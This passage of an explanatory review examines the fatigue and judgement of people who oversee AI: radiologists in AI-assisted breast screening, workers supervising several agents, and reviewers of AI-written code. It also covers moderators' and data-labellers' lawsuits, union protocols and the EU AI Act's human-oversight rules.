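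About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 1,000 women, that means about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. The trial reported a 44% reduction in reading workload.

The first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase.

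Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. The AI group had 12% fewer of these. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not appreciably worse.

These results don't contradict the experiment with the NHS readers. Suppose the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists' detection of those 10 falls from 71% to 39%. They would miss about three more of those cancers, but would still find more cancers overall if the AI helped them find four more among the other 90.

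Non-randomised studies of screening programmes in other countries had similar results. In Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while the reading workload fell by 33.5% and false positives became rarer. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Women who are screened in different years, or by radiologists who work differently, may also differ in other ways, so the Swedish trial remains the stronger evidence.

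A 44% drop in readings is a large reduction in work, but it doesn't measure fatigue or burnout. The mammograms that still need two readers are those with the highest risk, and they probably take more effort to read.

### Removing work or adding checks

The software in Sweden reduced work because it removed the need for most second readings. A tool that only adds marks to every image gives the radiologist more to check. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although the cases with many marks may have been harder. Liu and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which AI shortened reading times for normal images but could lengthen them for abnormal ones.

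It is uncertain whether AI saves radiologists time. Parikh and Lexa describe a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two thirds of the studies that measured time reported a reduction, but when the reviewers pooled comparable studies, they found no significant saving. More than half of the 48 studies had an actual or potential conflict of interest.

Disagreeing with AI also takes work. Some hospitals keep a permanent record of what the software marked, and some radiologists now explain in their reports why they rejected a false alarm. They have reason to be careful, since Parikh and Lexa cite evidence that people blame a radiologist more for missing something the AI had detected. Hospitals could reduce this work by choosing a tool with fewer false alarms. But the NHS readers' results show the risk of a tool that marks too little, because readers may assume that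 an unmarked image has nothing to find.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that taking away the easy cases could make the remaining work more tiring but also improve detection, because people find a larger share of abnormalities when they are common. Parikh and Lexa worry about radiologists who spend the whole day on complicated cancer scans with no normal ones in between. In the United States, many radiologists are paid by a measure of volume that does not fully reflect a case's complexity, so losing the quick cases could reduce their income.

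Radiologists are therefore most likely to get relief when software removes whole readings and the employer doesn't fill the time with more scans. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advised in 2012 that radiologists interpret no more than six CT or MRI scans an hour, and in 2022 the Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four. A department that used AI to exceed such limits could report higher productivity and still leave its radiologists as tired as before.

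## Office workers who supervise several AI tools and agents

Few office workers find out as clearly as a radiologist can from a biopsy whether their judgement was right. An analyst might have one AI tool summarise a market, another draft the slides and an agent update a spreadsheet, and then decide whether the results are good enough to send. If a figure is wrong, perhaps nobody finds out. Much of the research on these workers therefore relies on their own reports of fatigue and mistakes. Researchers know more about programmers, because software companies record every change to their code and who approved it.

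### The "AI brain fry" survey

In March 2026 the Harvard Business Review published an article on "AI brain fry" by Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues. The researchers came from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. By this definition it is not a form of burnout, and rest should relieve it.

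The researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, 48% men and 51% women, according to a commentary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Respondents described a mental fog, headaches and slower decisions, and 14% reported brain fry. The percentage refers to people who used AI at work, according to longform.social's *AI use can fry your brain, HBR study finds* (2026), a short summary of press coverage. If so, at most about 208 respondents had experienced it.

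Work that required a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort and 12% more fatigue. The 14% of people who reported brain fry also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. Axios reports that the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

People who handed routine work to AI reported less burnout. Interviews with programmers suggest how AI can both reduce and increase strain. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers said that repetitive coding now took less effort, but that they had moved from writing code to supervising it. A participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), who was accountable for AI output and so had to read it line by line, said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI."

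### Errors that people report themselves

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), the firm's summary of the article, states that brain fry can increase employee errors. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't establish this. The errors may have come first, since correcting mistakes is tiring. A demanding job could also lead someone to use many AI tools, become exhausted and make mistakes, even if overseeing AI contributed nothing.

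The number of errors also depends on the amount of work, as it does for radiologists on busy shifts. People who run several agents may well complete more tasks, so they could make more errors even if their judgement is as good as anyone else's.

Nobody checked the reported errors against the respondents' work. People can report only the mistakes they notice, and tired people may miss more of their own, which would make the difference look too small. Tired people may also feel less competent and so remember more mistakes, which would make the difference look too large. Because the same people rated their fatigue and counted their errors, a gloomy mood on the day of the survey could have raised both figures.

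The survey also described brain fry to respondents before asking whether they had experienced it. Headaches and mental fog are common and have many causes, but a description that links them to AI encourages people to blame AI. George Mason University's *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* (2026) says that workers had begun to use the phrase, while Wladawsky-Berger says that the researchers named the condition. If the name came from the researchers, respondents had even more reason to interpret ordinary tiredness as brain fry.

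BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in a workplace problem that better management could solve. It also benefits when AI adoption goes well, and an article warning of harm from AI doesn't obviously help with that. BCG's commercial interest is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the survey, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

People may also fail to notice their own mental effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of code, three of them with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses are a sign that the main task is using more of a person's mental capacity.

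The students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had AI help, but they did not rate their workload as higher. They were still 6.9% slower in a later quiz on the code, which they took without AI. White and colleagues conclude that the students misjudged how much effort they were spending. With only 20 students, however, the questionnaires could have missed a modest difference in perceived workload. The students may also have been slower in the quiz because some had skimmed the code and had more to work out. Quiz scores were high whether or not the students had used AI earlier, so their understanding did not appear to suffer.

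This experiment measured mental load over a few minutes, not exhaustion after a working day. But it gives some reason to think BCG's respondents could have underreported their effort as well as overreported it.

### What a study of observed errors would need

To find out whether overseeing AI makes people judge worse, researchers would have to measure errors directly. They could have the same employees oversee one agent on some days and four on others, in random order, with the same number of decisions each day. Each day's work would include some faulty outputs prepared in advance and some correct outputs that an over-strict reviewer might reject. The researchers could then calculate how well employees tell faulty outputs from correct ones (sensitivity) and how readily they reject outputs (response criterion).

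Researchers would also have to measure fatigue several times a day, with a reaction test and a short questionnaire that doesn't mention "brain fry". If fatigue causes the errors, people who become more tired should lose more accuracy. If accuracy falls by the same amount in people who aren't tired, the likelier cause is that nobody can follow four agents at once. In that case, supervising fewer agents would help, but rest would not help much.

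Such a study would need many faulty outputs. Suppose people catch 80% of faults when supervising one agent and 60% when supervising four. If every judgement were independent, researchers would need about 80 faulty outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more. Most companies would hesitate to put that many errors into real work, so the study would probably have to use realistic copies of it.

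### Burnout and the different uses of AI

BCG's finding on routine work has better support than its finding on errors. In *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, Fang, Han and Ma (2026) reviewed 43 studies, 20 of which measured burnout or one of its components, and concluded that AI's association with burnout depends on what the AI does. (This is not the Fang who surveyed Chinese radiologists.)

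Burnout was generally lower when AI took over some of people's work. Most of this evidence concerns software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In a randomised trial with 66 practitioners, the software reduced scores for exhaustion and detachment by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). In a study that followed 263 clinicians but had no control group, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. A smaller study found a drop from 42.1% to 35.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

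Fang and colleagues regard three randomised studies as their strongest evidence, but only the trial with 66 practitioners directly tests whether such software helps. A second trial randomly assigned clinicians to one of two note-taking tools and then switched them to the other. Burnout fell with both tools, but every clinician had one, so this result only compares burnout before and after. The third trial gave 120 nurses a programme that AI had tailored to them, apparently to treat burnout rather than to do any of their work.

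A doctor presumably still has to check the notes the software drafts. If so, overseeing AI does not have to be draining when checking takes less effort than the work it replaces. Checking may be less likely to save effort when someone oversees an agent doing unfamiliar work, or four agents doing different things.

Burnout was generally higher when software assigned or monitored people's work, as in a survey of 953 delivery riders in China. Here the software supervises the worker, the reverse of the situation in BCG's survey. Fang and colleagues also looked at workers' awareness of AI, meaning their beliefs and fears about it. None of these groups of studies covers people who supervise several agents.

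The review excluded commercial reports, so BCG's survey would not have qualified. It also excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on coding agents. Two of the included studies come closest to ordinary office use. A survey of 197 Australian workers found no significant link between the use of generative AI and burnout. A study that surveyed 416 South Korean professionals three times found no direct link either, but AI adoption was associated with more job stress, which was in turn associated with more burnout. This indirect link was weaker among people who felt confident with AI.

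A broader review by Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, examined 216 sources on how AI might harm workers. The team included researchers from the US government's institute for occupational safety. Of the 216 sources, 99 dealt with stress, fatigue or poor work-life balance from more intense work, and 52 of those were primary research. The review doesn't add much certainty, because most of the primary studies in the whole collection were cross-sectional. Schulte and colleagues also point out that such counts reflect how much people have written about a hazard, not how serious it is.

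### Fear of being replaced

Several studies that link AI to exhaustion are about people who fear for their jobs. Researchers call this fear "AI awareness", a confusing name because it doesn't refer to how well someone understands or supervises AI.

*Association Between AI Awareness and Emotional Exhaustion* (Zheng and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 303 employees of private companies in China in August 2024. It measured AI awareness with statements such as "I think AI could replace my job", and emotional exhaustion with five items from the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Employees with higher AI awareness were more emotionally exhausted (regression coefficient 0.65). The coefficient fell to 0.16 after accounting for job insecurity and how much work interfered with family life.

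They interpret this as a chain in which employees who expect AI to replace them feel insecure, let work intrude on family life and become exhausted. The survey took place only once, so the order of these steps is an assumption. Exhaustion may also make people more pessimistic about their prospects.

A person who has never used an AI tool can have high AI awareness, and someone who oversees six agents may feel safe in their job. To reduce exhaustion linked to AI awareness, an employer would need to give staff clear information about their future or offer retraining, as Zheng and Zhang recommend. Limiting the number of tools would not reduce it. The two kinds of strain may overlap, since a company that tells staff to run several agents each may also be planning to employ fewer people. A survey of AI use and exhaustion therefore needs to cover both.

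### How closely people check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, four working professionals and eight students. The interviewees said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well so far. One described being "more mindless" in a rush, when finishing the task mattered more than its quality. Some checked less on purpose, which can be a sensible use of time when little is at stake. Others realised only later that they had checked less, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

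The researchers then ran a laboratory study with 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault and failed an automatic check. In the other two, the code passed the check but contained a "silent" fault. For example, a program that calculated a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the automatic check covered only basic functions.

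Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results. The record of their actions shows that inaction was rarely the reason they missed a fault.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
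| Fixed the fault | 26, plus 2 by other means |

Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code, but neither was likely to reveal the fault. Most of the losses came at this stage. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but did not see what it meant.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. In 43 cases, they left a silent fault unfixed and rated their confidence, and in 34 of these they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a serious problem for any survey that asks people to count their own errors, because these participants would have left out most of the faults they missed.

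Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. More time may have helped them find faults, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults, while beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

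Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary time pressure or stakes in the laboratory, so the evidence on both is self-reported. One participant mentioned checking less because the tasks felt unimportant, which suggests that people might be more careful in a real job.

The study found no evidence that fatigue caused participants to miss faults. They fixed 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. However, they saw their results in between, which may have taught them what to look for and hidden some effect of fatigue. The study also had only six short tasks, and an employee who has been approving an agent's work for hours may behave differently.

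Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a task with a silent fault came straight after one where the automatic check had failed, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, people who oversee a reliable agent could become less alert again after a single success.

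### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests. Each is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

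The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
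| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. But the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%, which could mean that reviewers rejected more poor work or that developers abandoned more of it. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature.

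These results are evidence against a sudden, obvious drop in quality, because if overloaded reviewers had begun to let through many serious faults that nothing else caught, developers should soon have had to undo more changes. The results also show that a company can double its output without an immediate breakdown, at least if it buys its staff as much AI as they want and much of its code is new.

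Nobody measured strain, so these findings are not evidence against the claim that overseeing AI exhausts people. They also don't show that tired reviewers judge well. He and colleagues say that the load per reviewer doubled, but people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, so the number each reviewer looked at probably rose by about 60%. Much of this increase was approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after.

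Reviewers may therefore have coped by checking less. If most of them did, the study doesn't show how trying to read twice as much code carefully would have affected their judgement. AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people would have missed. As He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts and quick repairs miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, so the harm from lighter checking could appear later.

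The records show some signs of pressure. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, even allowing for their size. The delay might reflect tired reviewers, a longer queue or more difficult code.

Evidence from other organisations on whether people check AI-written code less carefully is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. However, it was only about 50% in early 2024,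 before the researchers found any trace of AI in the code, so these developers already worked with less review than others.

In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than changes written by people. He et al. also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes after adjusting for the changes' size, author and month. More comments may mean reviewers took more care, or that they found more to criticise.

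### Limits on tools, rotation and planted errors

The people most at risk of brain fry used several tools or oversaw several agents, so an obvious measure is to limit how many a person handles at once. The number of agents is probably only a crude guide to how tiring the work is, as the number of cars is for the remote workers who help self-driving cars. One agent that requests approval every minute may be more tiring than five that report once a day. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers let an agent finish a logical unit of work before it requests review, and specify in advance which actions need a person's approval. Both would reduce interruptions without necessarily reducing the number of agents.

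Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between jobs or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. Unassisted work is also meant to keep people skilled enough to recognise faults. Dissanayake and colleagues' results for beginners and advanced programmers suggest that this skill matters, although people may also need less effort to check code simply because they have become better at programming.

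Another proposal is to remove output targets for reviewers. The software company instead had a target for the number of merged changes. Its reviewers were also developers, so an hour of careful reviewing added nothing to their own output, and approving a change without comment helped the company towards its target as much as checking it thoroughly. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Reviewers could then spend their time on the changes that need it most.

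Employers could also track review time against approval rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. But reviewers also get faster with practice, and if an agent improves, more of its work should be approved. Measures of activity can also mislead. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who fixed a silent fault had spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% for those who did not fix it. Software that treated not typing as inattention would have been more likely to flag the participants who fixed the fault.

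Planted errors give more direct evidence. An employer puts known errors into an agent's output and records whether the reviewer catches them. A miss can lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence, since a reviewer who catches 80% of errors when rested will still miss one in five. The employer would need to look at results over weeks, and include correct outputs to see whether reviewers have started to reject everything.

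This tracking is workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge performance. The tracking may also stop working once reviewers know which number their managers watch. Keeping individual results from line managers would reduce both problems, but would make it harder to give a particular person a break.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures. The nearest thing to a trial is *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), in which programmers judged AI-written code using tests generated by an assistant. Those who used either of two versions of the assistant reported significantly less mental load. The researchers think this may be because the programmers had fewer suggestions to evaluate, which fits the idea of giving reviewers less to look at. But they measured load by questionnaire, which may miss some of it, since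 White and colleagues' students did not report the extra load that showed in their reaction times.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study found more faults after receiving feedback on their performance, which suggests that regular feedback could help. However, every participant received feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice. People may also dislike measures that make them check more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

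## What contracts, courts and laws require of employers

Most rules that apply to this work protect either the worker's health or the quality of the oversight. Moderators who sue seek compensation and safer conditions, while the EU's AI Act addresses whether the person overseeing a system can catch its faults.

### Facebook's settlement with US moderators

In 2018 Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator in California, sued the company over PTSD that she blamed on the images she had reviewed. Other moderators joined the case, and in 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $52 million. The settlement covered about 11,000 people who had moderated for Facebook in four states since 2015, whether or not they were ill, although Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'* describes it as a settlement with moderators who had long-term mental health problems. Each person was entitled to at least $1,000,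 and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The average was less than $5,000 a person before lawyers' fees, and the total doesn't show how many moderators were ill.

Facebook also agreed that its US contractors would offer weekly individual sessions with a licensed counsellor and screen applicants for emotional resilience. Under the agreement, the review software would mute sound and show videos in black and white by default. Google's reviewers had reported more positive emotions with greyscale images.

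The settlement's terms were meant to protect moderators, not to make their decisions more accurate. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and because the parties settled, no court decided whether moderation had made anyone ill.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He said that graphic content had left him with PTSD and that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. In 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and laid them off, about 185 moderators brought a second case against Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over the work.

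The moderators allege severe psychological trauma from material that included child sexual abuse and terrorism, according to the human rights institute IHRB. They rely on Kenyan laws against forced labour, human trafficking, unfair labour practices and the intentional infliction of mental harm. Context reports that Meta also faces lawsuits over workers' rights in Ghana.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and had not employed the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. It let both cases continue but did not decide whether Meta or its contractors had harmed anyone.

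In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed reports by a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, who had examined 144 of them and diagnosed PTSD, which was severe in most cases. A psychiatrist's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire score, but the moderators had volunteered for the examination, were suing for damages and had lost their jobs, and there was no comparison group. Psychologists interviewed 19 moderators in Seattle and found current PTSD in only one. Those moderators worked under very different conditions, so neither figure is a good guide to how common PTSD is among moderators generally.

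If the moderators win, companies that outsource this work could become responsible for conditions at their contractors. Today these companies can often argue that the contractor is the employer.

### A Spanish ruling on sick leave

In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that content moderation had caused a man's psychiatric problems. He had reviewed Facebook and Instagram content for a contractor owned by Telus, and had taken sick leave because of these problems. The court classified the leave as resulting from a work accident, not an ordinary illness, which in Spain means higher sick pay in the first weeks.

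The case concerned one man's benefits, so the court did not order the contractor to change how its moderators work. Because the court assessed only his medical history, its ruling is not evidence of how many of his colleagues were ill.

Many reviewers could not bring such a claim. EU-OSHA says self-employed reviewers in the EU have no guaranteed way to get psychological harm legally recognised as work-related.

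### Lawsuits against Scale AI

On 17 January 2025, six contractors who had worked through Scale AI's platform Outlier sued the US data-labelling company in a federal court in California, according to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. They hope to represent other contractors too. The case, Schuster v. Scale AI, is also against two related companies, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem. The contractors say the companies did not accurately disclose how disturbing the work would be (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*).

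Much of the work the contractors describe is closer to red-teaming than to labelling. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, a summary for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, mentions hours-long conversations with AI models about subjects such as suicide and child sexual assault. The model kept generating follow-up questions, so the contractors had to concentrate throughout.

The plaintiffs say they suffered depression, anxiety and PTSD, as well as moral injury and "institutional betrayal", meaning harm from an employer's failure to prevent or respond properly to distressing events at work. They are suing Scale for negligence and breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law. To prove negligence, they will have to show that Scale failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their illness. Proving the cause could be difficult if nobody assessed their mental health before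 they started work.

Scale told reporters in 2025 that it gives advance notice of sensitive content, lets people opt out at any time and offers wellness programmes. It also said it does not accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material. The court was still considering the legal claims when Epstein Becker Green wrote its undated account.

In a separate case against Scale over pay, former contractor Steve McKinney argued that the company controlled its workers so closely that they were really employees. He said it took periodic screenshots of their computers and docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that a court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement. It covers people who did this work while living in California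 between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale denied liability.

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing that kind of work. Because Scale settled, the court did not rule on whether its contractors were employees under this test. As employees, they would be entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks. They could also find it harder to sue for negligence, because California employees injured at work must usually claim on their employer's compensation insurance instead.

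### Unions' limits on exposure

Most lawsuits come after people have become ill. In June 2025 a new international alliance of moderators' unions called on companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt preventive measures throughout their supply chains, according to *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) by UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions.

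The measures appear as eight protocols in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, which draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers in six countries. These are the parts that deal most directly with strain:

| Subject | What UNI wants |
|---|---|
| Exposure | At most one hour of egregious content a day and five hours a week |
| Speed | No quotas for egregious content |
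| Choice | A transfer to another queue on request, without penalty |
| Counselling | An individual session of at least 45 minutes every month, with therapists independent of the employer |
| Care after leaving | At least 24 months of support |
| Training | Paid training every year for moderators and managers |
| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreements that do not cover health or working conditions |

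The other protocols call for permanent jobs with living wages, elected safety committees, protection for migrant workers and the right to form a union.

The one-hour limit would be a large change. The moderators abroad whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed averaged three hours a day on distressing material, so an employer would need three times as many people to review the same amount. UNI says that the limit mirrors practice in emergency services, but its own comparison of professions lists rotation, counselling and time off, with no hourly cap. Research on moderators doesn't specifically support a one-hour limit either, because the surveys linked distress more clearly to being exposed every day than to the number of hours a day. A moderator would have to work with egregious content on five days to use UNI's full weekly allowance, so longer periods away from it might be worth testing too.

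UNI also recommends compulsory debriefing after exposure to severe content, modelled on emergency service practice. This may not help, because a 2002 Cochrane review of single-session debriefing after traumatic events found no evidence that it prevented PTSD and advised against making it compulsory.

The demand to end quotas for egregious content is the most likely to help moderators and improve their judgement. Some moderators told UNI that they switched off the blurring tool because they had to see details to label an image precisely, and their performance figures fell if they left it on. Two others could hide egregious content altogether, but when they did, they received few or no tasks and were not paid for that time. Moderators working under such targets may not use tools that work in an experiment. More time per item would probably also reduce mistakes, although UNI did not measure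 accuracy.

Attempts to improve accuracy can also add to harm. UNI's interviewees described companies that made moderators watch a disturbing video again and again until they classified it correctly. A team leader elsewhere gave all the sexually explicit material to one worker who seemed best at handling it.

According to UNI, complaints about mental health were half as common among respondents who felt adequately trained. Better training may be the reason, but unhappy workers may also be more critical of their training.

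### Contractors' published terms

The protocols are voluntary. UN News (2026) reports that UNI was still building its alliance around them in March 2026, and that many workers sign agreements not to discuss their work, even with their families.

Teleperformance, one of the largest moderation contractors, signed a global agreement with UNI in 2022 that commits it to respecting union rights and collective bargaining. Its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective agreement. Telus Digital, by contrast, lists unionisation as a business risk in its annual report.

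A contractor may also be unable to adopt all the protocols on its own, because its clients largely decide the review policies, software and performance measures. If a contractor dropped its quotas but its client still expected the same output, its moderators might notice little difference. UNI therefore wants the technology companies to apply the protocols throughout their supply chains.

### Why task designers don't warn workers

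UNI wants job advertisements to say plainly that the work involves harmful material. Crowdworkers depend on the task description for this warning. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks involving sensitive content, 16 in industry and seven at universities, about how they decide what to tell workers.

Most designers felt responsible for workers but had no common standard to follow. One thought an accurate task description was enough, another used keywords such as "toxicity", and a third gave only a general warning about "sensitive or controversial material". One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen all such material online, while another worked with colleagues to decide how harmful each piece of content could be.

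Few designers faced any consequences for leaving out a warning. One said their company had guidelines but would not discipline anyone who ignored them. Only one described a quality department that checked every task before publication. At the universities, ethics boards had exempted all the designers' projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

Some designers also worried that warnings would harm their data. Two feared that extensive screening or disclosure would leave them with too few workers. Others were concerned that a warning would influence workers' answers. One wanted more "raw" reactions, and so chose not to use a platform's filter for people who had agreed to sensitive tasks.

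Feedback from workers can correct a designer's assumptions, but the most distressed workers may be the hardest to hear from. On one platform, people who left a task early never saw the feedback form. One designer told workers they could leave at any time, but those who did lost their pay. Another had stopped collecting feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their complaints.

Other designers thought warnings improved the data. One received more short, vague answers after failing to warn people adequately, and suspected they had paid less attention. Qian and colleagues did not test any of these beliefs against workers' accuracy or distress. They also can't show from 23 volunteers how often designers leave out warnings, and designers who don't think about workers' well-being were probably less likely to take part.

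A warning could change how people answer or who takes part, for example by putting off people whom the abuse targets. To separate these effects, a researcher could recruit only people who have agreed to sensitive work and then tell a random half exactly what they will see. A difference between the two groups' labels would show that the warning influences how people judge. If there is no difference, any change seen in ordinary tasks is more likely to come from who drops out.

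### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Legislation is also mostly about either workers' health or the quality of oversight, and several of the relevant laws do not yet apply.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People who oversee high-risk AI systems | Quality of oversight | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK testing scheme | Authorised testers of AI models | Safer models | Announced in November 2025 |
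| EU Framework Directive on safety and health | Employees | Workers' health | In force |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, with some rules for employees only | Working conditions | National laws due by December 2026 |
| ILO Convention 193 | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Working conditions | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign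 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article mentions fatigue, workload, breaks or the number of decisions one person may review. Suppose a company trains an employee well, gives her the authority to overrule its recruitment software and then has her check 200 decisions an hour, or one every 18 seconds. She may have every power listed in Article 14 but no time to use them. Her employer's duty to provide "necessary support" could perhaps include enough time and rest, but a regulator or court would have to interpret the phrase that way.

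Knowing about automation bias also does little good if the overseer has no time to check, and it doesn't help people who trust the system too little, as some radiologists do.

The Act has a more concrete staffing rule for software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes, as with two operators in a test car.

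Most moderators, chatbot raters, red-teamers and programmers supervising coding agents do not oversee systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The articles are more relevant to radiologists, because AI in medical devices can count as high-risk.

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

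### The UK scheme for testing models for child abuse imagery

Making sexual images of children, including with AI, is a crime in the UK, so a developer who tests whether a model will produce them risks committing an offence. In November 2025 the government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill so that it could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests.

The scheme is meant to find dangerous models before release. The government also promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that would keep illegal images from leaking and support the researchers' well-being. The announcement did not specify staffing levels, limits on exposure or a right to refuse.

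As in other red-teaming, a successful test produces the material that the testers hope to prevent. Software might reduce their exposure by checking the images first, but people would probably still have to look at some of them to find the software's mistakes. The scheme's rules could require testers to log their exposure and the faults they find, so that the experts could see whether protecting testers makes the tests less thorough.

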